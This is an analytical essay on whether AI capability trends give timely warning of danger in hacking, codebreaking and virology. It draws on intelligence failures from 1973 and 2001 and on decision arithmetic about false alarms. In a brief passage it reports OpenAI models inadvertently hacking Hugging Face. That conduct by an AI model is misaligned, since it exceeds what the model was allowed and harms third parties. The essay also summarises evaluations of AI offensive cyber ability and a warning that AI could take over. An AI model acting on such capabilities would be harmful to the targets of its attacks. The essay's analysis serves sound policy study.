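In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) said that criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real cyberattacks. Fox, who helped write the report, points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the previous year's edition had treated the risk as largely hypothetical. Also in February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes as a notable jump in hacking ability.

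The British government had an estimate of faster progress than the public did. In February, its AI Security Institute estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete with 80 percent success was doubling every 4.7 months. The institute published that figure in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by which time two new models had exceeded the trend.

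### Claude Mythos Preview

One of those models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave a few large technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. It later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Defense One (2026).

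The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test of Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. It reports both measures that Ann and Ben used for their fifty-step attack. Mythos completed 22 steps on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 on average and never finished. A newer version of Mythos then finished in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed.

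No one defended the simulated networks, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. There is little public evidence on how it would do against those. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* covers Senator Warner's account of a private briefing from the general who leads the National Security Agency (NSA). The general reportedly said that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems within hours in an authorised test. The NSA has not confirmed this, and Warner's summary does not include what access the model started with.

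In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on two skills separately. An attacker first has to find a flaw in a program, then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the program do something it shouldn't.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit capability. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests, while the gap was clear on newer, harder tests.

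The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was than its predecessors. No benchmark for this skill was still hard enough to show a difference.

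### What the hacking trend had warned of

Anyone who followed these curves had general warning. Peters' estimate came nine months before Mythos, AISI's came less than four months before it, and both showed hacking ability doubling in well under a year. Four months is enough time for a company to start installing security updates faster, but not for a government to complete a two-year security programme.

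The curves were much worse at predicting dates. Suppose an official in early 2026 wanted to know when a model would finish a 20-hour attack half the time. AISI's public figures, a time horizon of about an hour in mid-2025 that doubled every eight months, implied spring 2028. The Lyptus figures implied mid-2027. The newer version of Mythos did it by May 2026, though on only one simulated attack, which is not enough to establish a time horizon. Part of the error also comes from how much computing the testers paid for, since AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and Lyptus allowed two million, but a well-funded attacker could pay for the larger amount too.

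Epoch AI's seven-month error is smaller, but no one could have made that forecast beforehand, because Epoch AI built the index after the event, partly from tests that came out after Mythos.

AISI's tasks also became too easy to measure the best models. The longest task in its main set takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

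In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the time since the previous model, but that its hacking ability had crossed a threshold where it became frightening. Fox also wrote of a "dangerous threshold effect". The fifty-step attack had such a threshold. The curve could be right about the steps and still give little warning of the threshold, because nobody had marked the threshold on it.

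Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos gave defenders more time than the forecasts did. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it. In its December report, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If the same gap held for hacking, the buffer would end between August and December 2026, when anyone could download a comparable model.

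However, harm occurred before criminals got access. In July, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The hacking benchmarks measured whether models could carry out an attack when told to, so they did not show how often a model would attack by accident.

### Codebreaking, where the test came with the result

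Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and lets a browser check that a website is genuine. A flaw in a cryptographic method affects everything that uses the method, not just one program, and some of the affected hardware may take years to replace. Software makers can often fix a flaw in an ordinary program within days, so a useful warning has to come much earlier for codebreaking than for ordinary hacking.

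On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Mythos, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many current methods. Experts had reviewed it for two years. The attack effectively halved the strength of its keys, and finding and checking it took about 60 hours and $100,000. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no data at risk.

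No earlier public benchmark had measured whether a model could find an unknown flaw in a modern cryptographic method. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), for example, tested whether models could decode short messages in simple ciphers, including some from the pencil-and-paper era. Other tests used puzzles in which the designers had planted a weakness for the model to find.

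*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) filled this gap with 191 real methods, most of them entries in past US standards competitions. But Anthropic, which had helped build the benchmark, released it along with the HAWK result, so the first scores appeared at the same time as the event they might have predicted. Those scores were already high, with each of the five models tested breaking between 32 and 42 of 49 methods with known practical weaknesses. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, broke 32. The models also found flaws that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had reported.

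An alert analyst might have inferred some of this from other trends. Fluri and colleagues describe codebreaking as a mixture of mathematics and computer security, and AI was improving quickly at both. That would have justified commissioning a codebreaking test in 2025, but it would not have been enough to predict when the capability would arrive. According to Anthropic, models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed "in just one year".

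The HAWK result was a warning. Anthropic wrote that progress might not stop there and asked what researchers should do if a model broke a cryptographic method in real use. Just over four months later, on 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI explaining that each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods.

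They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, and the statement gives only "recent months", so outsiders can't tell how much lead time the July result gave. If one of the companies had already found its first weakness by July, the public warning came after that discovery.

The companies said in a joint statement that the discoveries were not an immediate threat to the public, and the American agencies' announcement had said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to Matishak and Martin. But the NSA's separate advisory, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), said that together with quantum computing they posed a "significant threat". Both descriptions can be right because, as the NSA noted, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for five years is harmless to a message that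 must stay secret for a week, but it threatens medical records and the names of spies, which must stay secret for much longer.

The timing was lucky in one respect, because governments and companies had already spent years preparing new cryptographic methods for the threat from quantum computers. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the new US standards. The day after the HAWK result, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at codebreaking, since the old methods were already being replaced. This supports Davis's argument for strategic warning, because preparations for one threat helped against another that no benchmark had pointed to. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

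### A virology test that models passed five years early

In biology, experts tried to forecast results on a specific test and were badly wrong. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the Virology Capabilities Test, whose designers worked with 57 virologists to write 322 multiple-choice questions about solving practical laboratory problems. The questions are hard to answer with a search engine. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access scored 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of them.

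For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. The median answer was after 2030. The institute then had the teams take the test and found that o3 had matched the best one by April 2025, more than five years before the median forecast. That was within months of the survey and before the institute published the forecasts.

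The test was new, so respondents had no public trend to extrapolate. AISI had some relevant evidence. Starting in mid-2024, models outperformed biologists with PhDs on its own laboratory troubleshooting questions, but AISI did not publish these trends until December 2025.

The median expert surveyed put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the top team on the test. AI had already done so when the study came out, so the estimates, taken literally, imply that the risk had risen fivefold by then.

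Laboratory evidence suggests that it had not. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's effects on biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use mid-2025 AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

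| Group | Median forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12 | 6.6 |
| Internet and AI | 27 | 5.2 |

About five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. With so few successes, the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances. But it does show that the forecast of 27 percent, or about 21 people, was far too high. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, with a median of 40 percent for the group with AI.

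So experts underestimated the test score and overestimated the practical help. These results are compatible because answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying it out. Planning an experiment falls between the two. AISI found that novices who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with novices who had only the internet. Even with a workable plan, a novice can still fail at the lab work, for example by ruining the cells.

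After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Even the 0.3 percent estimate was no higher than the earlier experts' baseline, although AI had passed the virology test between the two surveys. The surveys had different respondents and defined an outbreak slightly differently, but there is no sign that the forecasters treated the passed test as a fivefold increase in risk.

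Defences changed the risk estimates as much as AI ability did. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. For equally capable AI, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent if models had strong safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* and the institute's summary.

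### What an indicator of danger needs

Scores on Epoch AI's general index show which of two models is more capable, but not what anyone could do with them. An indicator in Grabo's sense has to start from a stated threat that specifies who would attack, with what resources, and against which defences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) similarly calls for both a sound account of how AI could increase biological risk and a robust way to test that account. The virology test specified neither an attacker nor a laboratory. AISI's simulated attack is closer to Grabo's standard because it describes an intruder already inside a poorly defended network.

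An indicator also needs a threshold set in advance. AISI acknowledged in May that its curve could not show when AI would reach any given threshold, and it had not said which score on its simulations would count as dangerous. Some companies do set thresholds. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But the company runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold, so outsiders cannot easily track how close a model is to it.

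The last requirement is a human baseline, which shows what people can already do without the model. The people tested must be like those who might misuse it. Comparing o3 with virologists showed that the model knew more than experts, but the worry was about novices, so the relevant comparison is between novices who have the model and novices who have only a search engine. For a state's hackers, the baseline would be a skilled team with ordinary tools.

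Active Site's trial came closest to meeting all three requirements. It tested a plausible threat against the right baseline, and forecasters said how a given result would change their estimate of the risk. If AI raised novices' success rate from 5 to 25 percent, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They expected 7 percent of novices to succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But each trial takes eight weeks in a laboratory and over a hundred volunteers, while developers can run a new model through a multiple-choice test in an afternoon.

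## Whether a public trend makes anyone act

An indicator that met all three requirements would protect people only if someone acted on it. Premise 6 holds that those who can act on the warning get it in time and act. In the DeepSeek affair, the officials who needed the warning never received it. In September 2001 and October 1973, leaders had a warning, or plenty of evidence for one, and still did not prepare.

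### September 2001 and October 1973

Davis concluded from the public record that American intelligence agencies gave strategic warning before the attacks of 11 September 2001. For months they told officials, clearly and often, that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was likely and becoming more likely. Many officials believed them. Studies had begun to recommend stricter screening of air passengers, closer cooperation between agencies and firmer enforcement of immigration law, but the government did not take measures in proportion to the threat.

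Officials accepted that the danger was real but would not accept the expense, public delays, and quarrels with lobbies and government departments that protection would involve. Some observers call this "inconvenient warning". Some officials also complained that analysts had little idea how wrenching it would be to move resources on the scale their reports implied, and one was indignant that analysts seemed to issue warnings to meet weekly quotas.

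Israel's plans in 1973 depended on its leaders' assumption that Egypt's preparations for an attack would give them 48 hours to call up the reserves (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). Israeli intelligence also relied on an informal checklist known as "the Concept", under which Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to prevent a counterattack deep into its territory. Analysts therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had decided to skip the opening air attack that its doctrine called for and send ground forces across the Suez Canal.

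Egypt had also held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, so that Israeli analysts would come to see a surge of troops there as normal. About a week before the war, it announced that it was calling up reservists for that year's exercise, and then that it had released 20,000 of them. Israel's commanders recognised the danger on 5 October and ordered a partial call-up on the morning of 6 October, the day of the attack.

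An earlier false alarm had made this worse. In May, the Israeli command had thought an attack more likely than it later did in October. A costly alert followed, but no attack came. As a result, David Elazar, the chief of staff, lost credibility. He later complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right.

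### Can better warning fix the problem?

The story about Elazar comes from a footnote in Richard Betts's *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), a well-known argument that such failures are inevitable. Betts blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and much less on analysts who miss the relevant data. He thought evidence would always be ambiguous and reforms would decay. The usual remedies, such as worst-case analysis or an official devil's advocate, either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. For example, leaders can easily ignore a devil's advocate when everyone knows that person was assigned to disagree.

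After the 1973 war, an official Israeli commission recommended making more room for dissent in intelligence analysis. Yet 14 months before Hamas attacked in October 2023, Israeli officials had a Hamas attack plan and dismissed it as "totally imaginative".

If Betts is right, more accurate graphs of AI progress will help less than their makers hope. But he argues that nobody can prevent every failure, so some warnings can still work. American and British intelligence warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine three months ahead. A former American intelligence officer, writing in The Cipher Brief, describes leading a company's intelligence team that reached the same conclusion. The company moved its people out of danger before the invasion. Governments imposed their heaviest sanctions and sent most of their weapons only after it began. They may have held back sanctions deliberately, since a threat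 loses its force once carried out, but that doesn't explain why they sent weapons late.

Copple recommends plans that start from ambiguous warning, based on what an adversary is ready to do, instead of waiting for certainty. She once watched American officers spend more than 90 minutes trying to define "unambiguous warning", and they ended further apart than they began. An equivalent plan for AI would start when models can complete most steps of an attack, without waiting for proof that they can complete all of them.

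### Which causes of failure apply to AI

Secrecy and deception, which did so much damage in 1941 and 1973, are smaller problems with AI. Companies do withhold some models, but none of them stages harmless releases to make a dangerous one look routine. People can still get used to a danger without being deceived, because after enough impressive models and no disaster, the next one looks normal too. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and exhausted tests designed to last for years, and that no single such milestone changed policy dramatically.

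Even good evidence can be interpreted in different ways. In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, the AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano went further, warning that AI could take over within six to twelve months and calling for a pause. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely confirmed METR's findings but interpreted them quite differently. He thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the speed-up, whereas METR tentatively attributed most of it to AI itself. He also argues that faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon surpass people at everything else, because progress in other fields may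 depend on data that is slow to collect.

An official who reads both interpretations can justify waiting, just as Israeli analysts in 1973 could explain the Egyptian troops at the Suez Canal as an exercise.

Warnings about AI also have a credibility problem that military warnings usually lack, because some of the loudest come from the companies building the technology. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, points out that LeCun had interests too, because he advocated open models, which such rules would hurt. A listener can therefore dismiss almost any expert's opinion as self-interested. This is a good reason to prefer measurements by outsiders, but most of the evidence for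 the recent acceleration came from inside Anthropic.

A pause in AI development would cost investors a great deal, and most of them would rather believe it is unnecessary. In 1973, Israel's leaders similarly found it easy to believe that Egypt would never attack a stronger army.

### Why a good alarm is usually false

False alarms are partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year of a dangerous jump in what AI can do. An indicator gives the alarm in 90 percent of the years when a jump is coming and in 20 percent of the years when it is not. These figures are only illustrative. Over 100 such years we would expect:

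| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Jump coming (5 years) | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| No jump (95 years) | 19 | 76 |

The alarm goes off in a total of 23.5 years, and a jump is coming in 4.5 of them, so the probability of a jump after an alarm is 4.5/23.5, or about 19 percent. Although the indicator catches nine jumps in ten, about four out of five alarms are false. The chance that the first three alarms are all false is 53 percent, and after three false alarms, whoever raised them may be in Elazar's position.

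The indicator looks even worse if we count correct predictions. It is right in 80.5 years out of 100, while someone who always predicts that nothing will happen is right in 95. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who rejected predictions of war every year from 1903 to 1950 and said he had been wrong only twice.

A better test is whether the alarm helps people make good decisions. Suppose a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L if the jump came. If the probability of the jump is *p*, the precaution saves *p* × L on average, so it is worth taking when

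*p* > C / L

If L is $10 billion, the answer depends on the cost:

- A precaution that costs $1 billion is worth taking above 10 percent. The alarm justifies it, because it raises the probability from 5 percent to 19.
- One that costs $3 billion requires 30 percent, so a single alarm is not enough.
- One that costs $50 million requires only 0.5 percent. It is worth taking even in a year without an alarm, when the probability is still about 0.7 percent.

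Participants in a 2025 meeting at the US Capitol called the last kind "no-regrets" actions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes these as steps that don't require confident predictions. Examples include building the government's own capacity to test models and rehearsing its response to an AI emergency.

A second indicator would help when precautions are expensive. If two independent indicators of this quality both raised the alarm, the probability would rise to 52 percent. But AI measures are seldom independent. Three of the four that Epoch AI examined depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so a change in how developers train models in those subjects could set off all three at once.

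The rule also has a weakness at the other extreme, where L is the loss of human civilisation and C / L is so small that almost any precaution seems worthwhile. Sarma and colleagues caution that precautions have hidden drawbacks, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow and research that never happens. Bad rules can also weaken defences, for example by keeping useful AI tools from people who protect computer networks. These drawbacks belong in C, although they are hard to measure.

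Officials may also have good personal reasons to wait for unambiguous warning, even when waiting is bad for their country. According to an article in The Cipher Brief, an official who acts on a false alarm is blamed personally, while many people share the blame for ignoring a true one. Even if both mistakes would harm the official's career equally, acting is the safer choice only when the probability that the alarm is true is above 50 percent. In the example above, an official protecting their career would therefore ignore an alarm that justified spending $1 billion.

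### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* makes a related argument. It draws on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Each student looked to the others to see whether there was an emergency.

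Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. He thought this mattered more than the alarm's value as evidence of a fire, since smoke under a door may be better evidence. He predicted that no event would make it socially acceptable to act on advanced AI until it was too late. After each advance, some experts would still say that the danger was decades away, and people who took it seriously would still risk looking silly.

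If he is right, a public trend has a disadvantage because it rises a little every month, so no single month is an obvious time for everyone to act together.

### How people reacted in 2026

Yudkowsky's prediction has held up poorly as a claim about what people can say in public, because worry about AI is now common among Americans. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both main parties, while 8 percent thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

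On 22 June, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI and hacking. They wrote that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

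The agencies issued their warning more than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos (The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks*, 2026) and six months after the UK AI Security Institute published its trend curve for hacking. A demonstration seems to have influenced the agencies more than the trend did. Still, the warning probably came before criminals could download a comparable model.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), approved on 31 August, made the comparison with September 2001 directly. The committee wrote that the most advanced language models could help terrorists carry out more destructive attacks and that safeguards might not keep pace, according to 凤凰网's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026), which draws on CNBC's coverage. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, said the country could not repeat the "failure of imagination" that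 investigators found after 2001, according to IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026).

American spy agencies have been much calmer in their assessments. Klippenstein found only three passages on the dangers of AI in their 2026 Annual Threat Assessment, the government's official list of threats, and none mentions extinction or superintelligence. He concludes that the agencies see AI as magnifying existing threats, and he agrees with them.

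The passages support him only in part. Two of the three concern keeping people in control of machines and reducing the risks of AI autonomy, which is not simply more of an old threat. His other main evidence, a threat assessment by the Department of Homeland Security, dates from the autumn of 2024, and time horizons have doubled at least three times since then. The assessments are better evidence of how the agencies rank AI than of how dangerous it is. Three general sentences in a long document do not count as a warning by Grabo's standard.

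Governments and companies have acted, though mostly in ways that require little of them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The most restrictive proposal, a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, has not yet become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and Reason describes it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

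Yudkowsky could fairly reply that people have only agreed that there are signs of danger and appointed someone to investigate. But Davis's account of 2001 fits these events better than the smoke experiment does. The students in the experiment doubted that there was an emergency, whereas in 2026 many people accept that the danger is serious but disagree about what to do or don't want to pay for it.

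### Warnings that speed up the danger

Several of the same warnings also called for more AI. The Five Eyes agencies urged companies to adopt it (Berger, 2026, *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*). The House committee wanted intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, though responsibly. Ben Buchanan, a professor, told the committee that AI posed a challenge similar to that of 2001 and concluded that the United States should keep its lead in "investing and deploying AI systems" (International Business Times, 2026, *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe, U.S. House Panel*).

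This advice can be sensible. Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and a country that falls behind may be less safe. But it also shows a difficulty that earthquake warnings don't have. A graph that shows AI becoming powerful enough to be dangerous also shows investors that it is becoming more valuable.

Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips. Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule, because any company that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A forecast of fast AI progress can likewise help to make itself true by attracting money and talent.

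A public forecast could shorten lead time considerably by attracting investment. Suppose a dangerous ability is five doublings of the time horizon away and each doubling takes seven months, which gives officials 35 months. If the forecast attracts enough investment to shorten each doubling to six months, they have 30. The warning is then useful only if it leads officials to start preparing at least five months sooner than they would have without it. Nobody has measured how much investment the public curves attract, so the size of this effect is unknown.

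### Warnings that remove their own evidence

A successful warning can also look like a mistake. Betts cites an example from the historian Avi Shlaim in which analysts predict an attack, and the enemy calls it off because it sees that it has lost the advantage of surprise. The analysts did their job, but their prediction turned out false, so people will trust them less next time.

Something similar may be happening with hacking. If Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to defenders first works, there will be fewer disastrous attacks, and people will have more reason to suspect that the company exaggerated. By June, Epoch AI was already asking whether the model's abilities were overhyped.

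But a warning about what an AI model can do can still be checked after defences have improved. A tester can give the model an old, unrepaired copy of a program and see whether it finds the flaw, whereas nobody can rerun October 1973 to see what Egypt would have done against a mobilised Israel. A warning about how much harm people would have done with the model is much harder to check, because that depends on what attackers would have tried.

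### Triggers fixed in advance

One remedy, proposed by Sarma and colleagues, is to set explicit triggers beforehand that would make officials reassess their plans. Their two examples are an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI taking over more than half of AI research. Either would force people who expected slow progress to revise their assumptions.

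In principle, agreeing on triggers in advance addresses several causes of failure. People can settle what evidence matters before anyone has a stake in the result. Officials who act on an agreed trigger have some protection if the alarm proves false, because they followed a rule. A trigger can also turn a point on a smooth curve into a distinct event, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought was missing. Davis wanted the officials who would have to act to help choose and monitor the indicators, so that when a threshold was crossed they would recognise their own reasoning and be less inclined to dismiss it. An article in The Cipher Brief proposes also naming a person to turn each warning into a decision, since at present the analyst's job ends with the warning and nobody is responsible for the next step.

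AI companies already use triggers of this kind in their safety frameworks, where they name dangerous abilities and commit to stronger protections when a model reaches them. These commitments can affect what companies do, as when OpenAI restricted its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities in September.

The weaknesses are serious, however. A company that judges its own models has a commercial reason to find that they fall short of the threshold, and it can rewrite a voluntary framework. Even honest people may disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold, as METR's review of Anthropic's early-warning threshold showed. The first RAND trigger involves a project of two working weeks, or 80 hours, but METR considered its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so its original tasks could not have shown that the trigger had been reached. Only the companies can measure the second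 trigger well.

Timing is another problem. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should take effect once a model has a dangerous ability, before the company releases it. That is soon enough for securing the model, but too late to start a precaution that takes two years. To get two years' notice, officials would have to set the trigger several doublings lower, where more of the alarms would be false.

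The same researchers advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because they think thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. A reasonable compromise would set higher thresholds for more burdensome responses. A modest score could automatically trigger easy steps, such as more testing and faster security updates. A higher score could oblige named officials to meet within two weeks and publish a decision on the more burdensome steps, with their reasons, even if they decide to do nothing.

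A fixed list of triggers can also mislead the people who rely on it. Israeli analysts carefully followed the Concept, a set of triggers chosen in advance. They watched for long-range aircraft and Scud missiles, but Egypt went to war another way. If officials in 2025 had agreed to act when a model reached a certain score on hacking tests, they would have had no trigger for codebreaking, because no suitable test existed. Somebody therefore has to revise the list regularly and keep looking for dangers that are not on it.
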